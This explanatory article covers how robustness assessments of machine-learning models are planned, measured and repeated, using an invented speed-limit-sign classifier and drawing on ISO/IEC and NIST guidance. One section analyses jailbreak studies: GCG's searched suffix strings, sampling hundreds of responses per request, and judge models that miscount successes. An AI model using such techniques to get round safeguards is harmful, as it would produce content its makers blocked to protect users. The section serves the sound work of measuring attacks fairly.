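# How robustness assessments of machine-learning models are planned, run, analysed and repeated

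## What a robustness assessment is and why it goes in rounds

A robustness assessment examines how well a machine-learning model maintains its performance when its inputs or surroundings change. Developers train a model on examples and normally test it on more examples of the same kind. A good score on that test doesn't show how the model will perform when its inputs no longer resemble those examples. Inputs can change because fog obscures a car's camera, customers misspell their questions to a chatbot, a hospital buys a new scanner, or someone deliberately alters an input to make the model fail.

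Evaluators from the developer, a buyer or an outside laboratory state an objective, plan tests, run them, analyse the results and decide whether the model meets the objective. One pass is seldom enough. The tests may turn out to be poor, the developers may change the model, or the conditions of use may change, and evaluators then repeat some or all of the work.

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A carmaker has a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that reads speed-limit signs from camera images. The carmaker wants to know how well the classifier reads signs in fog.

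### What robustness means

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a technical report by two international standards bodies, defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". The definition is deliberately broad so that it covers hardware failure as well as unusual data. No system can meet it literally, though. Any system that relies on a camera, for example, fails when the lens is covered. A draft glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), uses the weaker phrase "a variety of circumstances". Systems can meet that definition, but it doesn't specify which circumstances count.

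Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, make the idea testable by requiring evaluators to specify the domain of changes they will test against and how much loss of performance they will tolerate. A model is then robust if no change within the domain pushes its performance below the tolerated level. Without both specifications, a claim that a model is robust cannot be true or false. The tolerance depends on the application, so a model that supports clinical decisions is allowed a much smaller loss than a spam filter.

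Robustness in this sense differs from ordinary accuracy on new data. The usual accuracy test draws its inputs from the same source as the training data, and Ben Braiek and Khomh treat passing it as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The invented classifier shows why it is necessary. If the classifier misread a third of signs in both sunshine and fog, fog would not have reduced its accuracy, but it would still be too inaccurate to use in a car.

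### The basic notions

A perturbation is a change to a model's input or surroundings that evaluators test its robustness against. Some perturbations are accidental, as when heavy snow covers a traffic sign in a region where the developers collected no snowy pictures. Others are deliberate. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a model that labels a mole malignant after noise too faint for a person to see is added to the photograph. Evaluators can also imitate an accidental perturbation, for example by replacing part of a sign's image with white pixels to represent snow.

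The domain of use is the range of inputs and conditions that the makers intend the system to handle. The carmaker might specify speed-limit signs in one country, by day, with visibility down to 50 metres. If the classifier fails in thicker fog, it has not missed its objective, but the carmaker would want the car to detect that it had left the domain.

Specifying a domain of use is not enough when perturbations are deliberate, because an attacker looks for the worst input within reach. Evaluators therefore write a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. For example, a vandal might want cars to read a 30 sign as 80, have stickers but no access to the cars' software, and know nothing about how the classifier works. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy, similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities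 and knowledge. A figure for robustness against attack means little without a threat model, because a classifier that withstands stickers may fail against somebody who can edit the image between camera and computer.

Evaluators also need to define what they count. A test item is one image, question, task or scenario, such as a photograph of a sign in fog. A run is one execution of the test on one item or the whole set, such as passing 1,000 fog photographs through the classifier once. Repeating the same run can give different results, since many language models, the systems behind chatbots, choose their words partly at random. An attempt is one try by an attacker at one item, such as one placement of a sticker on a sign. If an attacker tries 20 placements on one sign and one works, the success rate is 1 in 20 counted by attempts but 1 in 1 counted by signs, so evaluators have to report which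 they used.

The Princeton University researchers ran each task five times, which can reveal variation that a single run would miss. An agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) may succeed at a task 70% of the time, but a single run records only a success or a failure. The researchers treat this as a question of consistency, which is whether an agent behaves the same way under the same conditions, and separate it from robustness, which concerns changed conditions. If an agent's results already vary when nothing has changed, evaluators cannot attribute a failure they saw only once to a perturbation.

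Two further notions describe how far chance could have moved a result. Suppose the invented classifier reads 910 of the 1,000 fog photographs correctly, or 91%. Another 1,000 photographs of different signs from the same roads would give a slightly different share. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. For a share p measured on n independent items, evaluators estimate it as

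√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.91 × 0.09 / 1,000) ≈ 0.009,

or about 0.9 percentage points. The items must really be independent for this to hold. A thousand photographs that show only 100 signs, ten frames each, carry less information than the formula suggests.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which here gives a range from 89.2% to 92.8%. The 95% means that if the evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh photographs, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true accuracy.

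### The six steps of an assessment

ISO/IEC set out the work as a flow chart of six steps. They describe it as a typical workflow, not as a requirement.

The evaluators begin by stating the robustness goals. They identify what they will test and choose metrics that can show whether the model meets the goals. This gives them a set of decision criteria, which they may ask stakeholders to approve. The carmaker's criterion could be an accuracy of at least 90% on speed-limit signs when visibility is between 50 and 200 metres.

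Next they plan the testing by picking the methods, describing the test environment, planning how to collect data and deciding which ranges and edge cases the data must include. They record the plan in a written protocol, which according to ISO/IEC should cover the rationale, the objectives, the design and proposed analysis, the methodology, and arrangements for monitoring, conduct and record-keeping. For more detail, ISO/IEC refer readers to the clinical investigation plan in ISO 14155, a standard for trials of medical devices. Investigators in a clinical trial commit to an analysis before they see any patient's outcome, so that they cannot later pick the one that makes the device look best. The carmaker would likewise state in its protocol, before testing, where the photographs come from, who labels them, what counts as a correct reading, and that the classifier passes only if the whole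 95% interval lies above 90%.

In the third step, the evaluators run the tests according to the protocol, in the real world, in simulation or both, and record the outcomes. For the classifier, the outcomes are its answers for each photograph. The evaluators then analyse the outcomes with the metrics from the first step, which gives the 91% and its interval.

The fifth step is interpretation, which means working out what the numbers from the analysis mean for the decision. ISO/IEC keep it separate from analysis. Here the best estimate is above the threshold but the lower end of the interval is below it, so the data are consistent with a classifier that meets the objective and with one that narrowly misses it. The sixth step is the decision. Under the carmaker's rule it is no, because the evaluators have not shown that the classifier meets the objective.

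When that happens, ISO/IEC have the evaluators examine how the process went and return to "the appropriate preceding step". The examination has to find out which step that is:

- If the misreadings cluster in photographs taken through a wet lens, and nobody had thought about wet lenses, the evaluators return to step 1 and add a goal.
- If the only trouble is a sample too small to separate 91% from 90%, they return to step 2 and plan a larger one.
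- If the camera was out of focus for an afternoon, contrary to the protocol, they repeat that part of step 3.

Evaluators who keep adding photographs until the interval lies entirely above 90% are more likely to conclude that the objective is met when it is not (a false pass). The plan for the larger sample therefore has to account for the earlier look at the data.

ISO/IEC's examples of what to do after an unmet objective are to add goals, modify or add metrics, measure other aspects and re-plan the tests. None of these steps changes the model. ISO/IEC mentions elsewhere that developers can make neural networks more resistant to adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause an error), though only to a certain degree. But an evaluator who treated the four listed steps as the only options could keep changing the test until an unchanged model passed. Evaluators therefore need to record each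 new round and their reason for starting it.

### What statistical, formal and empirical methods can show

The method chosen in the second step limits what evaluators can conclude from the assessment. ISO/IEC distinguish statistical, formal and empirical methods, and in practice evaluators combine them.

With statistical methods, evaluators measure performance on a set of test data and check whether it reaches a threshold, with a stated level of confidence. The fog test is an example. A later part of the series, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers these methods. The result holds for the conditions that the data represent. ISO/IEC warn that test inputs are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee anything about the system's performance. There is also no general method for judging whether a data set is relevant, so evaluators often have to rely on human judgement.

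Formal methods use mathematical proof to establish that a property holds everywhere in a domain. An analyst might prove that, for a given photograph, no combination of pixel changes below a certain size changes the classifier's answer from 30 to 80. Such a proof covers more inputs than anyone could test, but the analyst has to express both the property and the domain mathematically, and usually has to approximate because neural networks have so many inputs and parameters. Fog is hard to handle this way. An analyst can write a formula for haze and prove something about it, but the proof applies to the formula, and how well the formula matches fog on a real road still has to be measured.

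Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. For example, engineers might drive a test car on foggy mornings and judge whether it behaves satisfactorily. They may notice problems that nobody thought to include in a data set, such as headlights glaring off wet signs, but their judgement is partly subjective and a second team might not reproduce it. ISO/IEC conclude that evaluators usually need both statistical and empirical methods, and they regard the results of all three kinds of method as partial indicators.

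The methods also require different work when conditions change. If evaluators used a statistical test, they measure again and compare the results. If they used a proof, they check whether it covers the new conditions, and need a new one only if it doesn't. If they used a field trial, they can only try the new scenario and observe what happens.

### The three stages of NIST AI 800-2

ISO/IEC wrote about neural networks in general. For language models, the nearest counterpart is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that evaluators run and score with software. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026 and invited comments through March 31. The draft's practices fall into three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing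 and reporting the results.

NIST's stages cover much the same work as ISO/IEC's six steps, but with different emphasis. Choosing a benchmark replaces much of the data collection, since evaluators often use tasks that others have written. The middle stage includes designing a protocol, tracking results and debugging the evaluation, so evaluators repeat some of the work before reporting a result. The last stage ends in qualified claims about the model, whereas ISO/IEC's workflow ends in a decision on whether the model meets the objective. Anyone who has to approve or reject a system will therefore need to add that decision to NIST's scheme.

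NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published the guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. It builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the initial public draft. The NIST centre responsible is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The numbering of its evaluation guidance has also changed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, from November 2026, presents a draft numbered SP 2400-801, so a final AI 800-2 could well appear under another number.

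The draft concentrates on what a model can do, its capability. NIST adds, as quoted in the Princeton University comment, that many of the practices also apply to other properties such as robustness. This seems right for objectives, protocols, debugging and statistics, but adjusting prompts between runs does not carry over so easily. Evaluators who want to find the upper limit of a model's capability may reword their prompts from run to run until the model understands the task, and the International Network's guide allows this as long as they document each change. In a robustness test, rewording can remove the perturbation. If the evaluator rewords a misspelled question until the model understands it, the test no longer measures how the model handles misspelling.

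In the Princeton researchers' study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agents often coped with technical failures such as timeouts but went wrong when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and the study covered only a few benchmarks, with models dating from early 2024 to late 2025. Even so, the findings are a reason not to infer robustness from a capability score.

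### Three reasons for another round

Sometimes the test was inadequate. The carmaker's evaluators might discover that their simulated fog covered the whole image evenly, whereas real fog hides distant signs more than near ones. The classifier hasn't changed, so a new score on better images corrects the old one rather than showing an improvement or a decline. The Princeton researchers ran into this problem with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, where some of the official answers were wrong. When they restricted the analysis to verified tasks, almost every agent scored higher on predicting its own success, though the agents hadn't changed.

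When a test proves faulty, evaluators should repair it, rerun it on the same model and withdraw the old result. They should look for faults as carefully after a pass as after a failure. If they check only after failures, they will correct the errors that made the model look worse and miss those that made it look better.

When developers have changed the model, evaluators should keep the test the same so that they can attribute a difference in results to the change. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore wants the same scoring criteria and graders throughout. But if the developers retrained the classifier on the photographs it had misread, its results on those photographs now show what it has memorised, and the evaluators need new ones collected in the same way. They also have to repeat tests that the change was not meant to affect, since a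 classifier retrained for fog may have become worse in rain. Newer or more capable versions also need testing, because over the period of the Princeton study accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability, which includes robustness, improved only marginally. Even a real difference between versions may not come from the intended change. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that developers can credit a gain to one altered setting when it came from hidden randomness in training.

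The conditions in which a model is used can also change while the model and the test stay the same. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the examples of shifting economic conditions, changes in the make-up of a patient population and viruses that evolve. For the carmaker, the change might be a new design of road sign or sales in a country with denser fog. For deliberate attacks, a newly published technique has the same effect, because it enlarges what the attacker in the threat model can do. The old result is still correct for the old conditions, so the evaluators can repeat the test, get the same 91%, and wrongly assume that it applies to the new ones. They have to go back to step 1, restate the domain of use or the threat model, and collect new data to match.

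Evaluators often face more than one of these changes at once. Suppose the carmaker retrains the classifier and, in the same month, replaces the simulated fog with real photographs, and the score goes from 91% to 94%. The evaluators can't tell from these two scores how much the retraining achieved, but they can find out by running the old classifier on the new photographs. If it scores 93.5%, the retraining accounts for about half a point on those photographs, and the other two and a half points come from the change of test.

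## Stating the objective and choosing the metric

To turn "the model should be robust" into an objective that they can test, evaluators need to say what has to stay stable, what changes, how strong the change is, how much loss they will accept, and in which domain all this applies. The invented carmaker starts from a classifier that reads 95% of speed-limit signs correctly in clear weather, and writes:

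> Daytime fog that limits visibility to between 50 and 200 metres lowers the classifier's 95% accuracy on speed-limit signs in the country of sale by at most 5 percentage points.

This is the 90% minimum from the carmaker's protocol, restated as a loss.

### The parts of an objective

The carmaker wants accuracy to stay stable. Accuracy is measured over a whole set of photographs, so it can stay the same while individual answers change, for example if the classifier misreads some signs only in fog and as many others only in sunshine. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft of part 3 of the series, on statistical methods, describes requirements for individual outputs. *Stability* means that the output doesn't change at all under the perturbation. *Sensitivity* allows change within a limit, so the carmaker could let the classifier's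 confidence in "30" fall by up to ten points. If a system acts on its own outputs, evaluators can also test *reachability*, which is whether a sequence of outputs can lead to a particular state, such as a car doing 80 in a 30 zone. ISO/IEC warn that statistical tests can miss some of these sequences.

The draft dates from December 8, 2025 and may still change. The ISO/IEC project record at Serbia's standards institute lists April 28, 2026 as the close of voting, and ISO/IEC's own page still listed the standard as under development in June.

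The objective also specifies the change being tested. Ben Braiek and Khomh treat robustness as a causal relation between changes in the input and the model's performance. Evaluators can therefore attribute a drop in performance to fog only if the foggy and clear photographs are otherwise alike. If the carmaker photographs clear signs in cities and foggy ones on country roads, where the signs are older and dirtier, part of the drop may come from the dirt. The change can also be outside the input. When developers move a model to a chip with less precise arithmetic, ISO/IEC want them to check statistically that it still meets its thresholds.

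The objective must state how thick the fog is, because a sign 40 metres away looks much the same at a visibility of 900 metres as on a clear day. For attacks, it must state how many stickers, or how large a change to the pixels, the model has to withstand, because an attacker allowed to cover the whole sign with stickers will always succeed.

The tolerated loss also needs to be stated as either percentage points or a percentage of the original score. Starting from 95%, a loss of five percentage points leaves 90%, while a loss of 5% of the score leaves 90.25%. On 1,000 photographs the difference is two or three signs, which is enough to change the verdict when the result is close.

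### Robustness inside and outside the domain

ISO/IEC distinguish *in-domain* robustness, which concerns unusual conditions within the intended domain of use, from *out-of-distribution* robustness, which concerns conditions that typically occur outside it. Their example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. A cheap microphone or a rare English loanword is an in-domain difficulty, whereas Austrian German is out of distribution. The makers can test the recogniser on Austrian speakers without committing to support them, so that users know what to expect.

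A change in proportions can also take a system out of its intended distribution. ISO/IEC describe a domain with equal numbers of male and female speakers and a use in which 80% of speakers are male. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the recogniser is 90% accurate for men and 96% for women. Its overall accuracy is 93% in the intended domain and 91.2% in the new use, a loss of 1.8 points, although its accuracy for each group is unchanged.

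For the carmaker, fog with a visibility of 30 metres is out of distribution. ISO/IEC accept detecting such fog and handing control to the driver as a way of achieving robustness. The evaluators would then measure how often the car detects it and should also count false alarms, since a car that always hands over control would detect every case.

The draft is inconsistent about the border between in-domain and out-of-domain. ISO/IEC define the performance drop as the difference between in-domain and out-of-domain results in the passage on thresholds, but ask for the drop caused by perturbations inside the domain in the passage on verification. They also class attacks as in-domain, although an attacker has no reason to stay inside the domain. Writing the limits into the objective, as the carmaker does with its 50 and 200 metres, is safer than relying on either label.

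### The metrics and how they mislead

The table defines the main metrics for a single perturbation. A₀ is accuracy under normal conditions and Aₚ is accuracy under the perturbation.

| Metric | Formula | What the carmaker would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under perturbation | Aₚ = correct answers on perturbed items / all perturbed items | How often the classifier reads signs correctly in fog |
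| Performance drop | A₀ − Aₚ | How much accuracy fog costs |
| Failure rate | failed tests / all tests | How often fog changes the reading of the same sign |
| Attack success rate | successful attempts / all attempts, or items with at least one success in K attempts / all items | How often stickers achieve what the vandal wants |
| Violation probability | P(an input drawn from distribution D breaks the requirement) | How likely a misreading is on a foggy road of the stated kind |
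| Effective robustness | Aₚ − β(A₀), where β(A₀) is the accuracy under perturbation expected of a model with normal accuracy A₀ | Whether the classifier does better in fog than its clear-weather accuracy suggests |

A small performance drop does not show that a classifier reads signs well in fog. The invented classifier reads 91% of signs correctly in fog, a drop of 4 points from clear weather, and seems to meet the objective. A rival that reads 60% correctly in clear weather and 58% in fog has a drop of only 2 points. Dividing the two accuracies instead of subtracting them also favours the rival. Ben Braiek and Khomh give a robustness score of Aₚ/A₀, which is 0.967 for the rival and 0.958 for the better classifier. A classifier that answers "50" to every photograph has a drop of zero as long as the mix of signs stays the same.

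The drop can also make a better model look worse. If retraining raises the classifier to 98% in clear weather and 92% in fog, the drop grows from 4 points to 6, although the new version reads more signs correctly in both conditions. The carmaker avoids both problems by requiring at least 95% in clear weather and measuring the permitted loss from that 95%, whatever a later version scores.

Accuracy under perturbation is closest to what matters to a driver in fog, but alone it doesn't tell developers what to fix. If a classifier scores 91% in fog, fog is the problem if it scores 99% in sunshine, but not if it scores 91% there too.

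The failure rate comes from tests of individual items. In CheckList, a method for testing language software that ISO/IEC use as an example, evaluators swap neighbouring letters in a sentence or add a random web address to it, and check that the output stays the same. For sentiment analysis, which sorts texts into positive and negative, they might add a cheerful phrase and check that the score for "positive" doesn't fall by more than a set amount. Evaluators don't need to know the right answer for such tests, so they are easy to run on a large scale. But a classifier can pass a stability test and still be wrong, for example by reading a 30 sign as 80 in both sunshine and fog.

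Failure rates and performance drops can differ widely on the same photographs. Suppose the carmaker photographs 1,000 signs in both conditions, and the classifier reads 950 correctly in clear weather and 910 in fog. Its accuracy drops by 4 percentage points, but it may have misread 60 signs only in fog and 20 only in clear weather. If its other answers stayed the same, fog changed 80 readings. The failure rate is then 8% if evaluators count every changed reading, or 6% if they count only readings that became wrong. They have to choose between these definitions before they set a threshold.

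Attack success rates also depend on whether evaluators count items that the model gets wrong without any attack. If the classifier correctly reads 950 of 1,000 signs without stickers and misreads 300 of those 950 with stickers, the rate is 31.6%. If evaluators also count the other 50 signs, which it misreads with or without stickers, the rate is 35%.

The failure rate describes a particular set of tests, whereas the violation probability describes the model under a distribution of inputs. Evaluators can only estimate the violation probability, and it depends on the distribution they choose. If light fog is far more common than dense fog in that distribution, a classifier that always fails in dense fog can still have a low violation probability. A low probability also gives little assurance against attackers, who don't draw their inputs at random. When the probability is very small, ordinary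 sampling rarely produces a violation, so evaluators need special methods to estimate it.

Evaluators should handle some of the measures that ISO/IEC list with more care, including the entropy of a model's output, H = −Σ qₖ log qₖ, where qₖ is the probability that the model assigns to answer k. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one answer, and ISO/IEC regard consistently low values as a sign of robustness. But entropy is also low when a classifier is 99% sure that a 30 sign is an 80 sign, so the carmaker should use it only alongside a check that the answers are correct.

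Two other kinds of measure have no pass mark. *Separability* metrics estimate the smallest perturbation that could change the model's answer, and *curvature* analysis measures how sharply the model's output surface bends. ISO/IEC restrict both to comparing models. A carmaker could use them to choose between two candidate classifiers, but not to show that the chosen one is robust enough.

### Effective robustness

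The performance drop depends on both a model's resistance to change and its initial performance. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with two models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The first falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on a changed one, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. The second model classifies slightly more of the changed images correctly, but Taori and colleagues call the first more robust because it loses 5 points instead of 14.

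Their remedy is to ask how a model compares with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy. They collected 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and tested them under 213 conditions. From the 78 models that developers had trained without any special robustness technique, they fitted a line that predicts accuracy on changed images from accuracy on standard ones. They fitted it after converting each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), because the relation is close to a straight line on that scale. If β(x) is the accuracy that the line predicts for a model with standard accuracy x, the effective robustness of a model f is

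ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard images and acc₂ accuracy on the changed ones. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

For ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected to reproduce the original one, the line predicting accuracy on the new images from standard accuracy fitted almost perfectly. Models with newer designs did better on the new images, but hardly by more than their higher standard accuracy predicted. Most of the models above the line had been trained on much more data, and they weren't far above it. One was 2.1 points above the line, while a model trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it.

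A model with high effective robustness isn't necessarily good. Suppose the carmaker has tested many ordinary sign classifiers, and the fitted line predicts 88% accuracy in fog for a classifier that scores 95% in clear weather, and 72% for one that scores 85%. Developers take a classifier that scores 95% in clear weather and 88% in fog and retrain it with a new technique, after which it scores 85% and 80%. Its effective robustness has risen from zero to 8 points, but it reads fewer signs correctly in both conditions. The rival with 60% and 58% would have even higher effective robustness, because the line predicts only about 45% for it in fog.

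Taori and colleagues therefore add *relative robustness*, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), the change in accuracy under the perturbation when developers turn model f into f′. In the invented case it is −8 points. They found the same pattern in real models trained to resist small pixel changes. On one set of video frames, where the researchers scored each model on the worst frame among near-identical neighbours, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Those built on the common ResNet-50 design had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. A technique is worth using only if its effective and relative robustness are both positive.

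Effective robustness also depends on the baseline. Taori and colleagues point out that other changes may follow a different trend, or that the trend may depend on a model's design. ImageNet-A, one of the test sets they used, consists of images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it and better ones improved steeply, so the researchers had to fit separate lines below and above ResNet-50's accuracy. A carmaker with one classifier has no baseline. Effective robustness is useful for judging whether a training technique improves robustness beyond the baseline, but to approve a classifier the carmaker needs its accuracy in fog.

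Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to artificial changes, such as simulated fog, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to changes in naturally occurring images. The models they tested date from 2020 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, but the carmaker should still state whether its objective refers to real or simulated fog.

### Fixing the threshold before testing

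The ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to specify their robustness objectives and metrics at inception, the first stage of a system's life, and to set thresholds and justify them in the documentation. If they set no thresholds at inception, they must set them during design and development, taking a baseline performance evaluation into account. If they discover a new risk during development, they must add a threshold for it. Each part of the domain has its own threshold. Evaluators must test each perturbation separately where possible, and must also test meaningful combinations, such as fog with a wet lens.

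For performance drops, failure rates and violation probabilities, ISO/IEC count a system as robust if the measured value is below the threshold. Read literally, this rule means that a drop of exactly 5 points fails a threshold of 5, whereas the carmaker's "at most 5" allows it. The rule also doesn't cover what to do when chance could have moved the measured value across the threshold.

If developers set a threshold after a baseline evaluation that includes results in fog, they can choose one they already know the classifier will meet. The carmaker should therefore use only clear-weather results for the baseline, and fix the tolerance before anyone sees a score from fog.

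ISO/IEC don't say how large a loss is acceptable. They tell organisations to base the threshold on the task, the domain, the specific use, and existing knowledge and good practice. The carmaker has to justify its threshold by the consequences of misreading signs. A five-point loss means five more misread signs in every hundred, which may be tolerable if the car also checks speed limits against a map and only displays them to the driver, but would be hard to defend if the car brakes and accelerates based on the reading alone. Unlike the claim that "5 points is standard in our industry", this kind of justification gives an outside reviewer something to dispute.

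### Why attack success rates from different studies rarely compare

Researchers often compare attack success rates to argue that one system is safer than another or that one attack is stronger. Many of these rates come from tests of *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting a chatbot to comply with requests its makers trained it to refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these rates often don't support such conclusions. They liken the problem to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Adding patients wouldn't fix the comparison, because the two percentages have different *estimands*, the quantities being estimated.

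The number of attempts is a common cause. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak on a version of Meta's chatbot Llama 2, against 31% for an older method called GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. For their own method they collected 392 responses to each request and let a scoring model pick the most promising one. For GCG they generated a single response after 500 search steps. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, the probability of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is

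1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

The two figures therefore can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG a comparable chance by counting it as successful if any of 392 strings from its search works.

They also tested repeating requests without a jailbreak. They put 160 requests from an earlier study to a smaller version of Llama 2, 50 times each, with the model's word choice set to highly random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with about 50 attempts, while the plain requests reached 31% with one attempt each. The two studies judged success with different systems, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable either. Still, much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage could come from repetition.

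The average success rate of a single attempt is not enough to correct for this. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, 20 always succeed and 80 never do. The success rate is 20% with one attempt and still 20% with 49. If instead each request succeeds on 20% of attempts, the rate is 20% with one attempt but practically 100% with 49. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder form of this in Llama 2. As they made its word choice more random, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate for 49 attempts rose.

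Researchers sometimes use the same name for different metrics. Some use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several jailbreaks works, and others use it for the success rate of the best jailbreak. If one jailbreak works only on half of the requests and another only on the other half, "Top-1" is 100% in the first usage and 50% in the second. Attacks also look more effective when researchers tune them on the same requests they use to score them.

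The choice of requests matters as much. The 160 requests in the earlier study were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asks only how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two plainly acceptable requests. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models and presented them as a failure to enforce the policy, but answering an acceptable request is not such a failure. Comparing success rates between categories is just as risky, because nobody has checked that the requests about crime are as hard to get past a model as those about politics.

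Researchers also need to agree on what counts as a successful attack. For the vandal with stickers, success means that a car reads a 30 sign as 80. An evaluator who counts every misreading, including 30 as 20, will report a higher success rate for the same stickers. Success is harder to define for chatbots because people disagree about, for example, what counts as hate speech. Many studies never define it precisely.

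Finally, somebody or something has to apply the definition. With thousands of responses this is usually a program or another language model, known as a *judge*, and judges make mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the rate that researchers should expect to measure is

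TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems, each with a true success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of successes against the first system and counts 16% of failures as successes, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. A judge's overall accuracy therefore doesn't establish that a comparison is fair.

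The choice of judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues report results from another study in which a rule-based judge put a jailbreak's success rate at 24% against Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Researchers can correct for such errors if they know how often the judge makes them. Rearranging the formula gives

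α = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR),

which returns 50% for both systems in the example. To find the two error rates, people have to label a sample of responses by hand, separately for each system and each attack, and they need a clear definition of success to do it. Corrections for the number of attempts require a record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their own case study because the logged data from earlier work were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

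## Planning the tests and their size

Once evaluators have an objective and a threshold, they plan which inputs to test, under which conditions, and how many. The invented carmaker did not plan the number of inputs for its first test. Its rule required at least 918 correct readings out of 1,000 fog photographs. A classifier with a true accuracy of 91% in fog meets the objective, but it would pass this test only about one time in five.

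Suppose the carmaker has now retrained the classifier and is planning a new test with fresh photographs. All figures for this test are invented too.

### What goes into the protocol

The carmaker writes down the following before anyone sees a result.

| Entry | The carmaker's choice |
|---|---|
| Items and their source | 1,069 speed-limit signs, chosen at random from the national road register, each photographed once in clear weather and once in fog |
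| Perturbation and intensity | Daytime fog with visibility between 50 and 200 metres, measured beside the camera |
| Attacker's budget | None in the fog test; in a separate sticker test, three stickers and 20 placements per sign |
| Model version and settings | The retrained version, running on the chip that the cars use |
| Scoring | The classifier's top answer must match the sign; "no reading" counts as wrong |
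| Analysis | The drop in accuracy across the pairs, with a one-sided 95% upper limit |
| Decision rule | Pass if the upper limit is below 5 percentage points |
| Exclusions | Evaluators discard a pair only if the camera's log shows a fault, and decide this before they see the classifier's answers |

If the protocol doesn't specify the source of the items, evaluators may test the classifier on signs it saw in training. Under ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods, the content of test data should be independent of the training data as far as practical, so a new photograph of a sign from the training set is a poor test item. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST keeps the data secret in an evaluation programme it announced in July 2026, because scores rise artificially when test data get into the training data.

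Evaluators can cause a similar problem by adjusting prompts or settings on the items they later report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, but says the percentages are only a rule of thumb. If the carmaker collected 1,069 pairs and kept 30% for the final test, that test would have 321 pairs, far too few for its objective.

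If the protocol specifies only "fog", the evaluators can test on mornings when visibility is 190 metres. If it doesn't set the number of attempts for the attacker, they can stop trying stickers as soon as the result looks good. ISO/IEC measure robustness to attack as the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation. This limits the size of the change but not the number of attempts, and the carmaker has to limit both. The International Network's guide of July 2026 offers evaluators of chatbots little help here because it doesn't cover red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

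Settings matter most for language models that evaluators reach over the internet. Two providers may offer the same model with different input length limits or less precise arithmetic, so a drop in performance between two tests may come from a change of provider. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to record the provider, the model version, the settings for randomness and amount of reasoning, and whether safeguards were switched on.

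The scoring rule can change the result just as much. Suppose the classifier reads 983 of the 1,069 fog photographs correctly and returns "no reading" for 30 of the others. Its accuracy is 92% if the evaluators count those 30 as errors and 94.6% if they leave them out.

The choice of analysis also matters, even between versions of one test. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the items on which the two results differ. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that two common versions were considerably less likely than the others to detect a real difference. NIST evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks for its report AI 800-3 and found that a statistical model that also estimates each item's difficulty can quantify uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. Because an evaluator could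 defend several of these analyses, the protocol has to name one.

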